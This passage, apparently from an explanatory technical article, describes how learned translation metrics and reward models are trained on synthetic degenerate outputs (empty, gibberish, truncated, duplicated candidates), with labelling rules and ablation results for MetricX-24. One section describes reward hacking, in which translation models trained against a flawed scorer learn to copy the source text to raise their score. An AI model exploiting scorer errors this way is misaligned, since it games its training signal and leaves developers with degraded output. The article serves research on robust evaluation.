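# Training learned evaluation models on synthetic degenerate outputs: how it works in machine translation and how far it transfers

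## Learned scorers and the outputs they misjudge

Developers of systems that write text, such as translation programs and chatbots, need to know how good the output is, but asking people is slow and expensive. They often use a scorer instead, which is a trained model that takes a text and returns a number or a verdict on its quality. A scorer can rank competing systems, filter data, or provide the training signal for another model. The better scorers agree fairly well with human raters on ordinary output, but some of them also give fairly good scores to output that no reader would accept, such as an empty line, a sentence that breaks off after four words, or a fluent sentence about something else. Because these degenerate outputs fail in obvious, easily described ways, one possible remedy is to generate them in bulk, label them as bad, and add these synthetic examples to the scorer's training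 data. Much of the work on this remedy comes from machine translation, as does most of the vocabulary.

### From human ratings to a scoring function

A learned metric is a scorer that predicts the rating a person would give. Suppose a system is translating the German sentence *Der Zug nach Prag fährt heute um neun ab*, which a human translator has translated as *The train to Prague leaves at nine today.* The metric receives the source sentence, the system's output (the candidate) and sometimes the human translation (the reference), and returns one number.

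Developers start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already processed a great deal of text and can turn a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then add a small component that turns the vector into a score. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) uses the simplest one, a linear layer $\hat{y} = Wv + b$, where $v$ is the vector for the reference and candidate together, and training sets the weights $W$ and $b$. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) encodes the source, candidate and reference separately, multiplies and subtracts the vectors element by element to highlight differences in meaning, and passes the result to a small regression network. Google's MetricX metrics are simpler. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) joins the texts into one string, labeled "source:", "candidate:" and "reference:", and the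 network produces the score from that string.

All three fit the network to human ratings by minimising the mean squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i - f_\theta(s_i, h_i, r_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of rated translations, $s_i$, $h_i$ and $r_i$ are the source, candidate and reference of the $i$-th one (BLEURT leaves out the source), $y_i$ is the human rating, and $f_\theta$ is the metric with adjustable weights $\theta$, including those of the pretrained network. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce $L$. Because the errors are squared, an error of ten points adds a hundred times as much to $L$ as an error of one point.

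Most of the public ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where teams submit translations of the same test texts and the organisers have people assess them. For years the assessors mainly used direct assessment (DA), in which a rater, often a non-expert, scores the whole translation from 0 to 100. DA ratings are plentiful and cover nearly 50 language pairs, but they are noisy because raters use the scale differently. One may give a 70 to a translation that another gives a 50. Developers often correct for this by subtracting each rater's average from their scores and dividing by the rater's standard deviation.

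Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) ratings are more careful and more expensive than DA ratings. Professional translators mark each error and grade its severity, and the score is a weighted sum of the marks. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual weights as 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. If a system wrote *The train to Prague arrives at nine today*, with no full stop, a translator would probably mark *arrives* as a major error and the missing full stop as a minor one, for a score of 6. Higher scores are therefore worse, the reverse of DA. In the data behind MetricX-24, scores run from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). MQM ratings exist for only a handful of language pairs, so metric developers tend to train on both MQM and DA ratings.

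Metrics also differ in whether they need a reference. A reference-based metric compares the candidate with a human translation, while a reference-free metric uses only the source and the candidate, a task also called quality estimation (QE). One model can do both. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, train a single network on inputs with and without the reference, and MetricX-24 does the same. Reference-free scoring is the only option when nobody has translated the text yet, but it is also more vulnerable to error. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, point out that the input to the reference-free version of COMET doesn't specify the output language. If the source is German and the candidate is a good French translation, nothing in the input shows that the user wanted English. MetricX-25 fixes this by naming both languages in the input.

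### Two uses of pairwise accuracy

Researchers often test a metric by counting how many pairs it puts in the right order. They use the name "pairwise accuracy" for two different tests of this kind.

One test measures how well a metric agrees with human rankings. For whole systems, the tester averages each system's scores and counts the pairs of systems that the metric and the raters rank in the same order. Four systems make six pairs, so a metric that agrees with the raters on five of them has an accuracy of 83%. For segments, which are usually single sentences, the pairs are different translations of the same source. The version that Juraska and colleagues use for MetricX-24 also gives credit for correctly predicted ties.

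The other test needs no raters. The tester takes acceptable translations, damages each one, and counts how often the metric scores the original above the damaged copy. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) uses this test on 31,000 examples covering 35 kinds of damage, and counts a tie as a failure. For example, a metric passes if it scores *The train to Prague leaves at nine today.* higher than *The train to Prague*.

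A metric can do well on one test and badly on the other. Agreement with human rankings cannot reveal that a metric scores empty lines too high if hardly any of the rated translations are empty. The damaged-copy test can reveal it, but only when the metric fails to score the good translation above the empty line. A metric that gives the good translation 0.80 and the empty line 0.75 passes, as does one that gives them 0.80 and 0.

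### Reward models and judges

A reward model is a scorer whose output serves as the training signal for another model. A translation metric can fill that role, but the reward models behind chatbots usually learn from preferences instead of ratings. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks the better one, $y^{+}$, over the worse one, $y^{-}$. The reward model $r_\theta$ gives each response a number, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

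$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x, y^{+}) - r_\theta(x, y^{-})\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The value of $\sigma$ is the probability that $y^{+}$ wins under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If both responses have the same score, that probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. A lead of 3 for the better response reduces the loss to about 0.05. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Preference data therefore lack the fixed floor of DA ratings, where 0 means a completely inadequate translation. They record only that $y^{-}$ was worse than $y^{+}$, not whether it was worthless. Metrics and reward models overlap, though. Rei and colleagues also trained a version of COMET on better and worse pairs, with a loss that pulls the better candidate closer to the source and reference than the worse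 one.

A judge is a language model that gives its verdict on an answer in words. When checking answers, it typically takes a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and outputs YES or NO. Some judges are general-purpose models that are prompted without any training on the task. This approach is also used in translation, where the output is a score. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, prompt a commercial model to rate each segment, and use earlier human ratings only to choose among prompts and models. Other developers fine-tune a judge on candidate answers labelled correct or incorrect. These data contain no scale or ranking, and the wrong answers tend to be real attempts at the question. If the question is when the train leaves, a typical wrong answer is *at ten*, and a reply with no content is much less likely to appear.

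### Why the fit gives no protection

The train sentence can go wrong in many gross ways:

| Type of degenerate output | What the system returns |
|---|---|
| Empty | (nothing) |
| Gibberish | although nine window borrow the minister seven green |
| Fluent but unrelated | She put the kettle on and called her brother. |
| Truncated | The train to Prague |
| Duplicated | The train to Prague leaves at nine today. The train to Prague leaves at nine today. |
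| Looping | The train to Prague to Prague to Prague to Prague |
| Padded with invented content | The train to Prague leaves at nine today, and passengers should bring warm clothes. |
| Copied from the source | Der Zug nach Prag fährt heute um neun ab. |
| Wrong language | Le train pour Prague part à neuf heures aujourd'hui. |

Translation researchers call several of these outputs hallucinations, particularly the unrelated sentence. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) defines hallucinations as severe errors detached from the source.

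BLEU, a metric from 2002 that is still widely used, counts the sequences of one to four words that the candidate shares with the reference and lowers the score if the candidate is too short. An empty string shares nothing with any reference, so BLEU gives it zero without any training. BLEU is less reliable on other bad outputs. If a system returns the reference twice over, nearly half of the word sequences still match, and the score is roughly 45 out of 100. If it returns only *The train to Prague*, every sequence matches, only the length penalty lowers the score, and the result is roughly 29. Meanwhile *Today's train for Prague departs at nine o'clock.*, a perfectly good translation, scores close to zero. That last defect is the reason to want a learned metric, which can respond to meaning. However, neural metrics do not guarantee that an empty string scores zero, as Zouhar and colleagues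 note.

The squared-error loss is summed only over rated translations. Suppose none of these is an empty line, and two functions agree on all of them, but one gives an empty line the worst possible score and the other gives it a good score. Both functions have the same loss, so the ratings provide no reason to prefer the first. The trained metric's score for an empty line then depends on how the network generalizes from the ordinary sentences it was trained on.

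Most of the rated translations are ordinary sentences. Lo, Larkin and Knowles (2023), in *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)*, observe that the systems in WMT's evaluations are typically high-performing. Guerreiro and colleagues describe MQM collections as extremely unbalanced, with too few critical errors. Zouhar and colleagues think COMET's training data probably contained no empty candidates with a rating of zero. Bad output is hard to find even when researchers look for it. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) gathered 300 hallucinations in two language pairs only by searching large pools of text from unfamiliar domains. Sellam and colleagues warned that older ratings become outdated as systems improve from year to year, and the same improvement probably makes bad examples rarer in each new batch.

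Human ratings do cover a few of these outputs. Guerreiro and colleagues found translations in the DA data that every annotator had scored 0. Coverage must also vary by type, since dropped phrases probably turn up in real ratings far more often than exact duplicates. Even without such ratings, a metric's pretrained network may separate gibberish from prose well enough on its own. Sparse coverage means only that fitting the metric to the ratings does not prevent a failure.

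It also leaves open why a bad guess should come out as a respectable score rather than an absurdly low one. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), a study from outside translation, suggests a possible answer. It reports that as inputs grow less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. Under squared error, that best guess is the average of the training ratings. Zouhar and colleagues found that the mean DA rating in WMT data lies between 0.51 and 0.91 of the maximum, depending on the languages. A metric that fell back on its average would therefore score an empty line as a middling or even a good translation. This remains a conjecture, because Kang and colleagues did not study translation metrics and found exceptions to the pattern,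 including adversarial inputs.

The coverage argument applies to the other scorers with small changes. A preference loss constrains the score of an empty reply only if some of the training pairs have an empty reply as the loser. When a judge is fine-tuned on real attempts, its training data has no labelled examples of answers that attempt nothing.

### Where degenerate outputs come from

Some degenerate outputs come from faulty systems. Lo and colleagues report that one system in the 2023 WMT competition returned an empty string for 14 segments of Hebrew news. Systems early in training do worse, so Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, deliberately obtained bad translations by saving early snapshots of a Japanese–Chinese system, whose output was nonsensical and repetitive. People who work on languages with little training data routinely deal with weak systems, and they score them with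 metrics known for working well on strong ones.

Other degenerate outputs come from systems optimised against the scorer. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a translation model produces several candidates for each source sentence, the scorer rates them, and the training step makes above-average candidates more likely and below-average ones less likely. If one candidate is the source sentence copied unchanged, and the scorer rates it above the real translations, the training step makes copying more likely. The next batch then contains more copies, and after enough rounds the model usually copies. This is called reward hacking, which means that a trained system raises its score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of improving its output. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to repeat the source in certain language directions when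 trained with a reference-free metric. Generating many candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one can cause a milder version of the problem without retraining, because it also selects partly for the scorer's mistakes.

A scorer needs to be more reliable when bad outputs come from optimisation against its scores than when they come from a faulty system. A faulty system produces empty lines regardless of how they are scored, so a scorer that catches 99 bad outputs in 100 is nearly as useful as a perfect one. Under optimisation, training makes the bad outputs that the scorer misses more common, so the same detection rate may be of little help.

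## How the synthetic examples are made and labelled

A synthetic example has the same parts as a rated translation, but a script changes the candidate and the developers assign the score, which replaces the human rating $y_i$ in the loss. If they add thousands of empty candidates with the worst possible score, a metric that gives empty lines good scores no longer fits its training data. The script has to produce the intended failure in dozens of languages without anyone reading the results. The assigned score should also be close to what a rater would have given, which turns out to be harder to achieve.

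### From two categories to seven

The first synthetic data for MetricX followed a failed sanity check. A reference-based metric should score a copy of the reference at least as well as a machine translation. When Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *MetricX-23*, ran this check with DEMETR, their metric often failed it. To fix this, they built an example from every reference in WMT's DA data from 2015 to 2022, with a copy of the reference as the candidate and the best score on the scale. They then built a second set with an empty string as the candidate and the worst score. Each set had a little over 180,000 examples. They don't mention any failure on empty lines that prompted the second set.

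The version that Google later released to the public had a wider range of synthetic examples. The model card for *MetricX-23* lists seven categories. MetricX-24 has nearly the same list, but it includes empty lines and drops one punctuation category. The examples in the table are invented. The reference is *The train to Prague leaves at nine today.* and the system's translation is *Today's train for Prague departs at nine o'clock.* Labels run from 0 (best) to 25 (worst).

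| Category | Raw material and operation | Label | Resulting candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Replace the candidate with an empty string | 25 | (nothing) |
| Gibberish | Draw random words from the vocabulary of all references, up to about the length of the reference | 25 | minister although seven borrow the lamp window green |
| Fluent but unrelated | Take the reference of some other sentence of similar length | 25 | My sister bought two lamps at the market. |
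| Undertranslation | Remove 20–80% of the words from the end of the system's translation | 5–25 | Today's train for Prague |
| Duplication | Write the system's translation twice, with a space in between | 25 or 15 | Today's train for Prague departs at nine o'clock. |
| Missing punctuation | Remove the final punctuation mark from the reference | slightly worse than 0 | The train to Prague leaves at nine today |
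| Reference-matching | Copy the reference unchanged | 0 | The train to Prague leaves at nine today. |

Gibberish and unrelated sentences are roughly as long as the reference. Google doesn't explain why, but if the lengths didn't match, a metric could learn to spot many of these examples by length alone.

For MetricX-24, the developers sampled 500 examples from each of 49 language pairs, so a full category has 24,500. The exception is missing punctuation, for which they took 250 examples for each of 11 punctuation marks, 2,750 in all, which keeps full stops from outnumbering the rarer marks. For the released MetricX-23, Google had sampled 500 examples per target language, so all the pairs that translate into English shared one set of 500.

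None of the seven categories covers translations that loop on a phrase, add invented content, copy the source or come out in the wrong language, all of which are failures described in the previous section. Two of the categories differ in purpose from the rest. The reference-matching examples train the metric to recognise what deserves a perfect score, and the missing-punctuation examples train it to detect a small flaw.

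Google added another category of good examples in MetricX-24. The model card for *MetricX-24 (XXL)*, the largest released version, describes them as perfect translations of multi-sentence segments, meant to reduce a bias against long translations when the source or reference is also long. The card doesn't explain what caused the bias, but the duplicated translations may have contributed, since they are long and always labelled bad.

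### Scoring part of a translation, or two copies of it

An empty line is easy to label because it deserves no credit, but developers disagree about how much credit to give a truncated translation, which still conveys something.

To make undertranslations for the released MetricX-23, Google removed a random sentence from translations that had several, and some words from the end of those that had only one. Both kinds received the worst score, so a translation missing one sentence out of five had the same label as gibberish. MetricX-24 instead used graded labels between 5 and 25 for cuts of 20% to 80% of the words. One example in the MetricX-24 paper has a label of 12.75.

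Google has not published the rule that turns a cut into a number. The model card for the released MetricX-24 contains no formula, and in it Google describes the public repository as code for running the finished metric, so the script that built the training data is probably not there. The simplest rule that fits both ranges is a straight line. If $p$ is the share of words removed,

$$\text{label}(p) = 5 + 20 \cdot \frac{p - 0.2}{0.6}$$

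A cut of 20% then gets 5, a cut of 80% gets 25, and each percentage point in between adds a third of a point. Solving for 12.75 gives $p = 0.4325$, so the printed example would have lost about 43% of its words. This is a guess, and at least one other formula is possible. A label of 25 times the share removed also gives 5 for a 20% cut, and under it the printed example would have lost exactly 51% of its words. However, it gives only 20 for an 80% cut, which is below the stated maximum.

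Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) do publish their labelling rule, in *HydraQE*. HydraQE scores speech translations without a reference, using the source audio and the written translation. They borrowed the approach from MetricX and made their examples from reference translations, either removing a random sentence or cutting 30–60% of the words. The label is half the share of characters that remain, on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). They halve the share because a cut damages the text's fluency as well as its meaning. That reasoning fits a sentence that breaks off in the middle better than a paragraph missing one whole sentence, because the remaining sentences are still fluent, but the rule treats both cases the same way.

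With HydraQE's labels converted to the MetricX scale, a translation that has lost half its text has a label of 25 in the released MetricX-23, about 19 in HydraQE, and 15 in MetricX-24 if its rule is linear. For a cut of 30%, the labels are 25, about 16 and about 8. A human rater might differ from all three, since a professional who marked the whole missing part as one major error would score the translation 5 under the usual MQM weights.

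Duplicated output is also hard to label. The MetricX-24 paper gives it a label of 25 in one table and 15 in another. Both are severe for an output from which a reader can recover the full meaning. Under the linear rule, a label of 15 would make saying everything twice exactly as bad as leaving out half, and 25 would make it as bad as saying nothing. A severe label can be justified if the purpose is to stop a system from producing duplicates at all, but it is then a policy more than an estimate of what a rater would say.

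### Fitting labels to the rating scale

Labelling synthetic examples with the worst possible score requires a scale that has one. The worst score is 0 for raw DA ratings and 25 for capped MQM ratings, but DA ratings corrected for each rater's mean and spread have no fixed worst score. In the WMT data that Juraska and colleagues used for MetricX-23, these corrected ratings ran from about −17 to 5, with most between −1 and 1, and no value stood for a perfect or worthless translation. The team therefore clipped the ratings, raising those below −1 to −1 and lowering those above 1 to 1. Clipping had other advantages for training, and it gave the synthetic examples two endpoints to use as labels.

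But clipping removes the difference between moderately bad translations and very bad ones. If a rater's scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 15, a translation that the rater scored 65 has a value of −1 after correction and clipping, and so does one scored 0. An empty line labelled −1 therefore has the same value as many flawed but readable translations. MQM ratings, which MetricX uses in a later stage of training, can distinguish them better.

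Guerreiro and colleagues set the bottom of the scale differently for xCOMET. They averaged the corrected ratings of translations that two or more annotators had all scored 0, and made that average the zero point of a scale from 0 to 1. They set the top the same way, using translations that every annotator had scored 100. A 0 on this scale is much closer to "worthless" than a value one standard deviation below a rater's average.

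MetricX-25 has the opposite problem, because its scale no longer has a worst possible score. WMT moved from single sentences to longer passages, and the MQM score of a long passage can exceed 25 because it has room for more errors. In their MetricX-25 paper, Juraska and colleagues therefore removed the cap from the human ratings and the metric's output, but they reused the synthetic examples from MetricX-24 without relabelling them. A long passage with six major errors now scores 30, while an empty candidate is still labelled 25, so the empty one counts as better. The team acknowledges the mismatch in a footnote and considers it small, since most of the synthetic examples are single sentences, for which 25 is a reasonable score for a very bad translation. That seems right for sentences, but the metric has no synthetic labels that score an empty translation of a whole passage as worse than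 an empty translation of a sentence.

### Synthetic hallucinations in xCOMET

xCOMET marks errors in the text as well as giving a score, so its developers think of synthetic data in terms of errors and not of whole bad outputs. Guerreiro and colleagues added what they call synthetic critical errors to their MQM data, in three forms.

The first replaces the translation with a random sentence, much as MetricX does. One printed example pairs a German headline about a military jet flying low over a Portuguese beach with two English sentences about a deal and cautious optimism.

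The second method replaces the translation with a sentence that is close to the source in meaning but doesn't translate it. To find one, the developers turn sentences in both languages into vectors with a multilingual encoder and look for a vector that points in nearly the same direction as the source's. The result is a harder example than a random sentence, because a metric that only checks whether the source and candidate share a topic would accept it.

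The third form imitates looping. The script picks two to four consecutive words from the translation and repeats them between one and ten times. One printed example begins as a question about the situation on an island and then repeats "the island" over and over. MetricX-24's duplication category has no such loops, because each example contains the whole translation exactly twice.

xCOMET derives the score of a sentence from its marked errors. With $c_{\text{min}}$, $c_{\text{maj}}$ and $c_{\text{crit}}$ as the numbers of minor, major and critical errors,

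$$e = c_{\text{min}} + 5\,c_{\text{maj}} + 10\,c_{\text{crit}}, \qquad \text{score} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{25 - e}{25}\right)$$

When a score is calculated by counting errors, the label for a completely wrong output depends on how many errors it is divided into. One critical error gives a score of 0.6, and three give 0. If the developers marked an unrelated sentence as one long critical error and applied the formula, its label would be 0.6, which is far too high. They do not state which sentence scores they assigned to the synthetic hallucinations.

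Guerreiro and colleagues also trained xCOMET on DEMETR, which MetricX's developers used as a test. DEMETR contains many smaller errors, such as a wrong number or a missing noun, and each type of damage has a severity grade. xCOMET's training data therefore cover a wider range of damage than MetricX's, but DEMETR loses its value as a test for xCOMET.

### When the assigned label is wrong

Nobody reads the synthetic examples one by one, so some of their labels must be wrong. How much this matters depends on the category. An empty translation should score 25 whatever the reference is, but a reference with its final full stop removed should score just above 0 only if the original reference was a nearly perfect translation.

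References are often imperfect. When Karpinska and colleagues selected sentences from WMT for DEMETR, they found several translation and grammar errors. One English sentence implied that Japan was the world's seventh-largest island, but the Japanese original said this of Honshu. If the full stop is removed from such a reference, the MetricX recipe gives it a label near 0, although its serious error should carry a penalty of about 5 points. The label is then wrong by several times the small penalty the example was meant to teach. MetricX-24's developers suspect that imperfect references spoiled their missing-punctuation labels in this way. Some removals may not even be mistakes, for instance if the source is a headline without a full stop.

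Reference-matching examples depend on the same assumption, but a faulty reference does less damage as long as the metric is given the reference. The metric can then learn that an exact match deserves a perfect score, however good the reference is. Without the reference, the same example would label a possibly faulty translation of the source as perfect. Google left these examples out when it trained the reference-free versions of MetricX-23, reasoning that they only make sense with a reference.

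MetricX-24 dropped a punctuation category covering Chinese, Japanese, Hindi and Bengali sentences that end in a Latin full stop instead of the language's own mark. Some of its synthetic examples had the wrong mark in the candidate, and others had it in the reference and the correct mark in the candidate. As the model card describes the labels, both kinds got a score slightly worse than perfect, so the second kind penalized correct punctuation.

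Undertranslation labels can be too harsh or too mild, because the script cuts a system's translation, not the reference, and bases the label only on the length of the cut. Suppose the system produced *The train to Prague leaves at nine today, and passengers should bring warm clothes*, and the last six of the fourteen words are invented. A cut of 43% removes those six words and leaves a complete translation with a stray comma at the end. The linear rule gives it a label of 12.6, a heavy penalty, even though the cut improved the translation. Less extreme cases, such as a news sentence that loses only a closing *he told reporters on Tuesday*, are probably more common. If the system's translation already had three major errors, a cut of 20% leaves most of them in place, and a label of 5 is much too mild.

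Replacing a whole sentence is safer, unless the replacement is chosen for its similarity to the source. xCOMET gives an example of a similar but unrelated translation for a German headline that means a comet has been discovered and an interstellar guest is crossing our solar system. The replacement is "Comet crossed by other star solar system". This is broken English, but it mentions a comet, a crossing and the solar system, so a rater who didn't know where it came from might well take it for a very bad translation rather than a hallucination. A replacement closer to the source makes a more useful training example, but its label is less certain.

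Labels are least certain for small edits. To test xCOMET, Guerreiro and colleagues used a tool that automatically damages good translations. One of its operations masks some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text, and they note that the result is sometimes close to a paraphrase of the original. On Chinese–English data, the larger xCOMET model found no error in 17% of these filled-in translations, compared with 0.2% of those in which the tool had inserted or removed a negation. Some of that difference is presumably due to errors the metric missed, but some of the 17% may have contained no serious error. Labelling such translations as bad makes a scorer look worse than it is in testing, and would teach it to penalize good paraphrases if the same labels were used in training.

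Krahn and Fosler-Lussier avoided small edits because changing one or two words can transform the meaning or hardly affect it, and a script cannot determine which. In the train sentence, changing *nine* to *ten* makes passengers miss the train, while changing *leaves* to *departs* makes no difference. They used only severe damage, for which a rough label is good enough. When HydraQE replaces words with random ones, for example, it changes 40–60% of the text.

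Even labels for gross damage were difficult to combine with human ratings. HydraQE has three output components on a shared network, trained respectively on human DA ratings, MetricX-24 scores and xCOMET scores. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier found that adding the synthetic examples to the first component's training data slightly reduced its agreement with human raters. They think the likely reason is that scores computed by a fixed rule are distributed differently from human scores. They therefore used the synthetic examples only for the other two components, which still scored poor translations too high.

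There are two ways to get better labels than a rule can provide. One is to have people check the examples. Karpinska and colleagues read every source sentence and translation in DEMETR, replaced or edited the bad ones, and corrected the automatic edits by hand, with paid freelancers for some of the harder categories. DEMETR has about 1,000 examples of each type of damage, all of them translations into English, while MetricX-24 has 24,500 per category across 49 language pairs. Hand-checking is most useful for small errors, where labels are least reliable, and adds little for empty lines and gibberish.

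The other way is to have an existing metric assign the scores. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on translation for 1,600 languages, took 2 million source sentences, translated each with five systems, and scored the results with the reference-based MetricX-24. This produced 10 million labelled examples for training a reference-free metric, which, much like HydraQE, has a separate output component for such examples. Unlike scores from a rule based on length, a metric's scores vary with the quality of each translation. But these are ordinary system outputs, so they include degenerate ones only when one of the five systems fails. If MetricX-24 scores such an output wrongly, the new metric learns the same mistake.

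## Mixing the examples into training and what it changed

Every synthetic example in training takes up space that could have gone to a human-rated one. A metric trained on too few synthetic examples may still give empty translations good scores, while one trained on too many may fit the script's labels at the expense of the raters' judgements. For MetricX-24, Google used a small share of synthetic examples in the first stage of training and almost none in the second. It then trained the same metric with and without synthetic examples to measure their effect.

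### The dose in each stage

In the first stage, the developers train the pretrained network on DA ratings. In the second, they continue from the best saved version, mainly on MQM ratings. Google had chosen this order for MetricX-23 because MQM ratings are better but scarce. It had about 114,000 of them in three language pairs, compared with roughly a million DA ratings in 40. MetricX-24 also includes one DA rating for every four MQM ratings in the second stage, so that training still covers the languages without MQM ratings.

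The synthetic examples enter both stages. In the first, the developers add one example from each category for every 100 human ratings, and in the second, one for every 5,000. The network processes 256 examples before each adjustment of its weights, and it makes 16,000 adjustments in the first stage and 8,000 in the second. The number of examples it sees from each category is therefore about

$$\frac{256 \times 16{,}000}{100} \approx 41{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{256 \times 8{,}000}{5{,}000} \approx 410.$$

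| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | DA | MQM and DA, 4 to 1 |
| Synthetic examples per category | 1 per 100 ratings | 1 per 5,000 ratings |
| Examples seen per category | about 41,000 | about 410 |
| Passes through a category of 24,500 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| How often an empty line turns up | 2 or 3 in every batch | 1 in about 20 batches |

The 410 empty lines average about eight for each of the 49 language pairs. Both totals are slightly too high because the synthetic examples take up some of the 256 places. The developers also keep the saved version that agrees best with human ratings, which may have been saved well before the last adjustment.

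In MetricX-23's second stage of training, Google added empty lines and reference copies at 2% each, compared with 0.02% per category in MetricX-24's second stage. MetricX-23 trained for up to 3,000 steps of 256 examples each, which comes to at most about 15,000 examples of each kind, drawn from only about 2,000 different ones.

Training for HydraQE, the speech translation metric, starts with only synthetic examples. Their share falls linearly to 0.5% over the first 5,000 of 70,000 steps, then stays at or just below that level. With eight examples per step, this schedule uses about 22,500 synthetic examples in five categories, nine-tenths of them in the first 5,000 steps. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier tuned the schedule for agreement with human ratings, so it may not be the best one for catching degenerate outputs.

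### How 410 examples can change a metric

Even one example in 5,000 can matter, because the squared-error loss gives extra weight to examples that the metric gets badly wrong. An error of $e$ adds $e^2$ to the loss, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score is $2e$. Suppose the metric gives an empty line a 5, which would be a decent score for a real translation, while the label is 25. The error of 20 adds 400 to the loss, as much as 100 ordinary translations that the metric misjudges by 2 points each. The slope is also ten times as large for the empty line as for any one of those translations.

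At one in 5,000, the empty lines in this example still make up only about 2% of the total loss, but they all push the metric's scores in the same direction. The metric scores some ordinary translations too high and others too low, so late in training their effects nearly cancel. Because the empty lines have identical candidates, the network can probably fit them with a small change that barely affects ordinary sentences. Their effect also shrinks as the metric improves. Once it gives an empty line a 24, the example adds only 1 to the loss, and further empty lines do little good or harm. Some optimisers, including the one Google used for MetricX-23, limit the size of each adjustment, which reduces the effect of a single unusual batch.

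This argument assumes that the synthetic labels are on the same scale as the human ratings. In the first stage, the ratings lie between −1 and 1. If an empty line were labelled 25 and the metric scored it 0, that example would add 25², or 625, to the loss. A human rating could add at most 4, as long as the metric's scores also stayed between −1 and 1. If one example in 100 were an empty line, the empty lines alone would add more to the loss than all the human ratings combined.

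Developers therefore have to rescale the labels. For MetricX-23, Google moved them to the ends of whichever scale the human ratings used, and it presumably did the same in the first stage of MetricX-24. If high values mean bad translations and the conversion is linear, a label of 25 becomes 1 and a label of 0 becomes −1. The printed undertranslation example, labelled 12.75, becomes 0.02, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

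Clipping changes the balance between synthetic and real examples because it limits the metric's error on an empty line. Rescaling shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it leaves the balance unchanged. With clipping, the largest error is 2, which adds 4 to the loss, as much as 25 ratings that the metric misses by 0.4 each. An error that large still has a substantial effect on training, even with only one empty line per 100 ratings.

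The change of scale between the stages causes a further complication. By the end of the first stage, a metric that has learned to penalize empty lines gives them a 1, the worst score available. In the second stage the worst score is 25, so a score of 1 is now 24 points too low. The metric's scores for real translations are off too, and training on MQM ratings corrects them. This training probably stretches the old scale, raising the scores of empty lines along with those of other bad translations. However, few MQM ratings are near 25, so they do little to set where the far end of the scale should be. The 410 synthetic examples may be most useful here, though this is an inference from the set-up and no experiment has isolated the effect. Google had thought that a single scale would be easier for the network to learn, but found that switching scales did not reduce agreement with raters.

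### How much survives the second stage

Later training can undo what a network learned earlier, so synthetic examples in the first stage might have little effect by the end. Google tested this on a smaller version of MetricX-23, with 3.7 billion weights, using the sanity check from the previous section, in which a copy of the reference should score at least as well as a machine translation. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the two without decimals are approximate.

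| Stage one | Stage two | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DA | none | 31 |
| DA and synthetic | none | 91.03 |
| none | MQM | 80–90 |
| none | MQM and synthetic | 98.57 |
| DA | MQM | 46.20 |
| DA and synthetic | MQM | 82.03 |
| DA | MQM and synthetic | 91.93 |
| DA and synthetic | MQM and synthetic | 97.53 |

Most of the benefit from the first stage remained after a second stage with no synthetic examples. Accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, still well above the 46% of a metric trained without any. Using synthetic examples only in the second stage gave 92%, and using them in both stages gave nearly 98%. Google ran the last experiment too late for the 2023 competition and submitted a metric with synthetic examples in the second stage only. MetricX-24 uses them in both.

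The effect of DA ratings on how a metric scores reference copies also persisted through later MQM training. A metric trained only on MQM ratings passed 80–90% of the time, but one trained first on DA ratings and then on the same MQM ratings passed less than half the time. Reference copies deserve a perfect score, however, and the effects of training on degenerate outputs may fade faster or more slowly.

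### Four versions of the same metric

The main experiment on MetricX-24 compared four versions of the hybrid metric, which works with or without a reference. All four trained on DA ratings in the first stage. In the second stage, one trained on MQM ratings alone, one on MQM and DA ratings, one on MQM ratings and synthetic examples, and one on all three. The versions without synthetic examples in the second stage had none in the first either, so the comparison measures the combined effect of adding them to both stages and cannot separate the effect of the 41,000 examples from that of the 410.

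The developers measured each version's pairwise accuracy on seven categories of synthetic outputs. The figures below are percentages, for scoring with a reference.

| Category | Neither addition | DA ratings | Synthetic examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 51.43 | 53.57 | 94.14 | 97.29 |
| Gibberish | 99.86 | 99.71 | 99.71 | 99.71 |
| Fluent but unrelated | 81.00 | 92.14 | 99.14 | 98.71 |
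| Undertranslation | 68.75 | 82.25 | 96.25 | 96.25 |
| Duplication | 87.57 | 99.57 | 94.43 | 99.43 |
| Missing punctuation | 83.66 | 85.62 | 84.97 | 82.35 |
| Reference-matching | 76.00 | 72.86 | 79.86 | 75.14 |

The percentages are consistent with 400 test items for undertranslation, 153 for missing punctuation and 700 for each of the other categories, so they can be converted into error counts.

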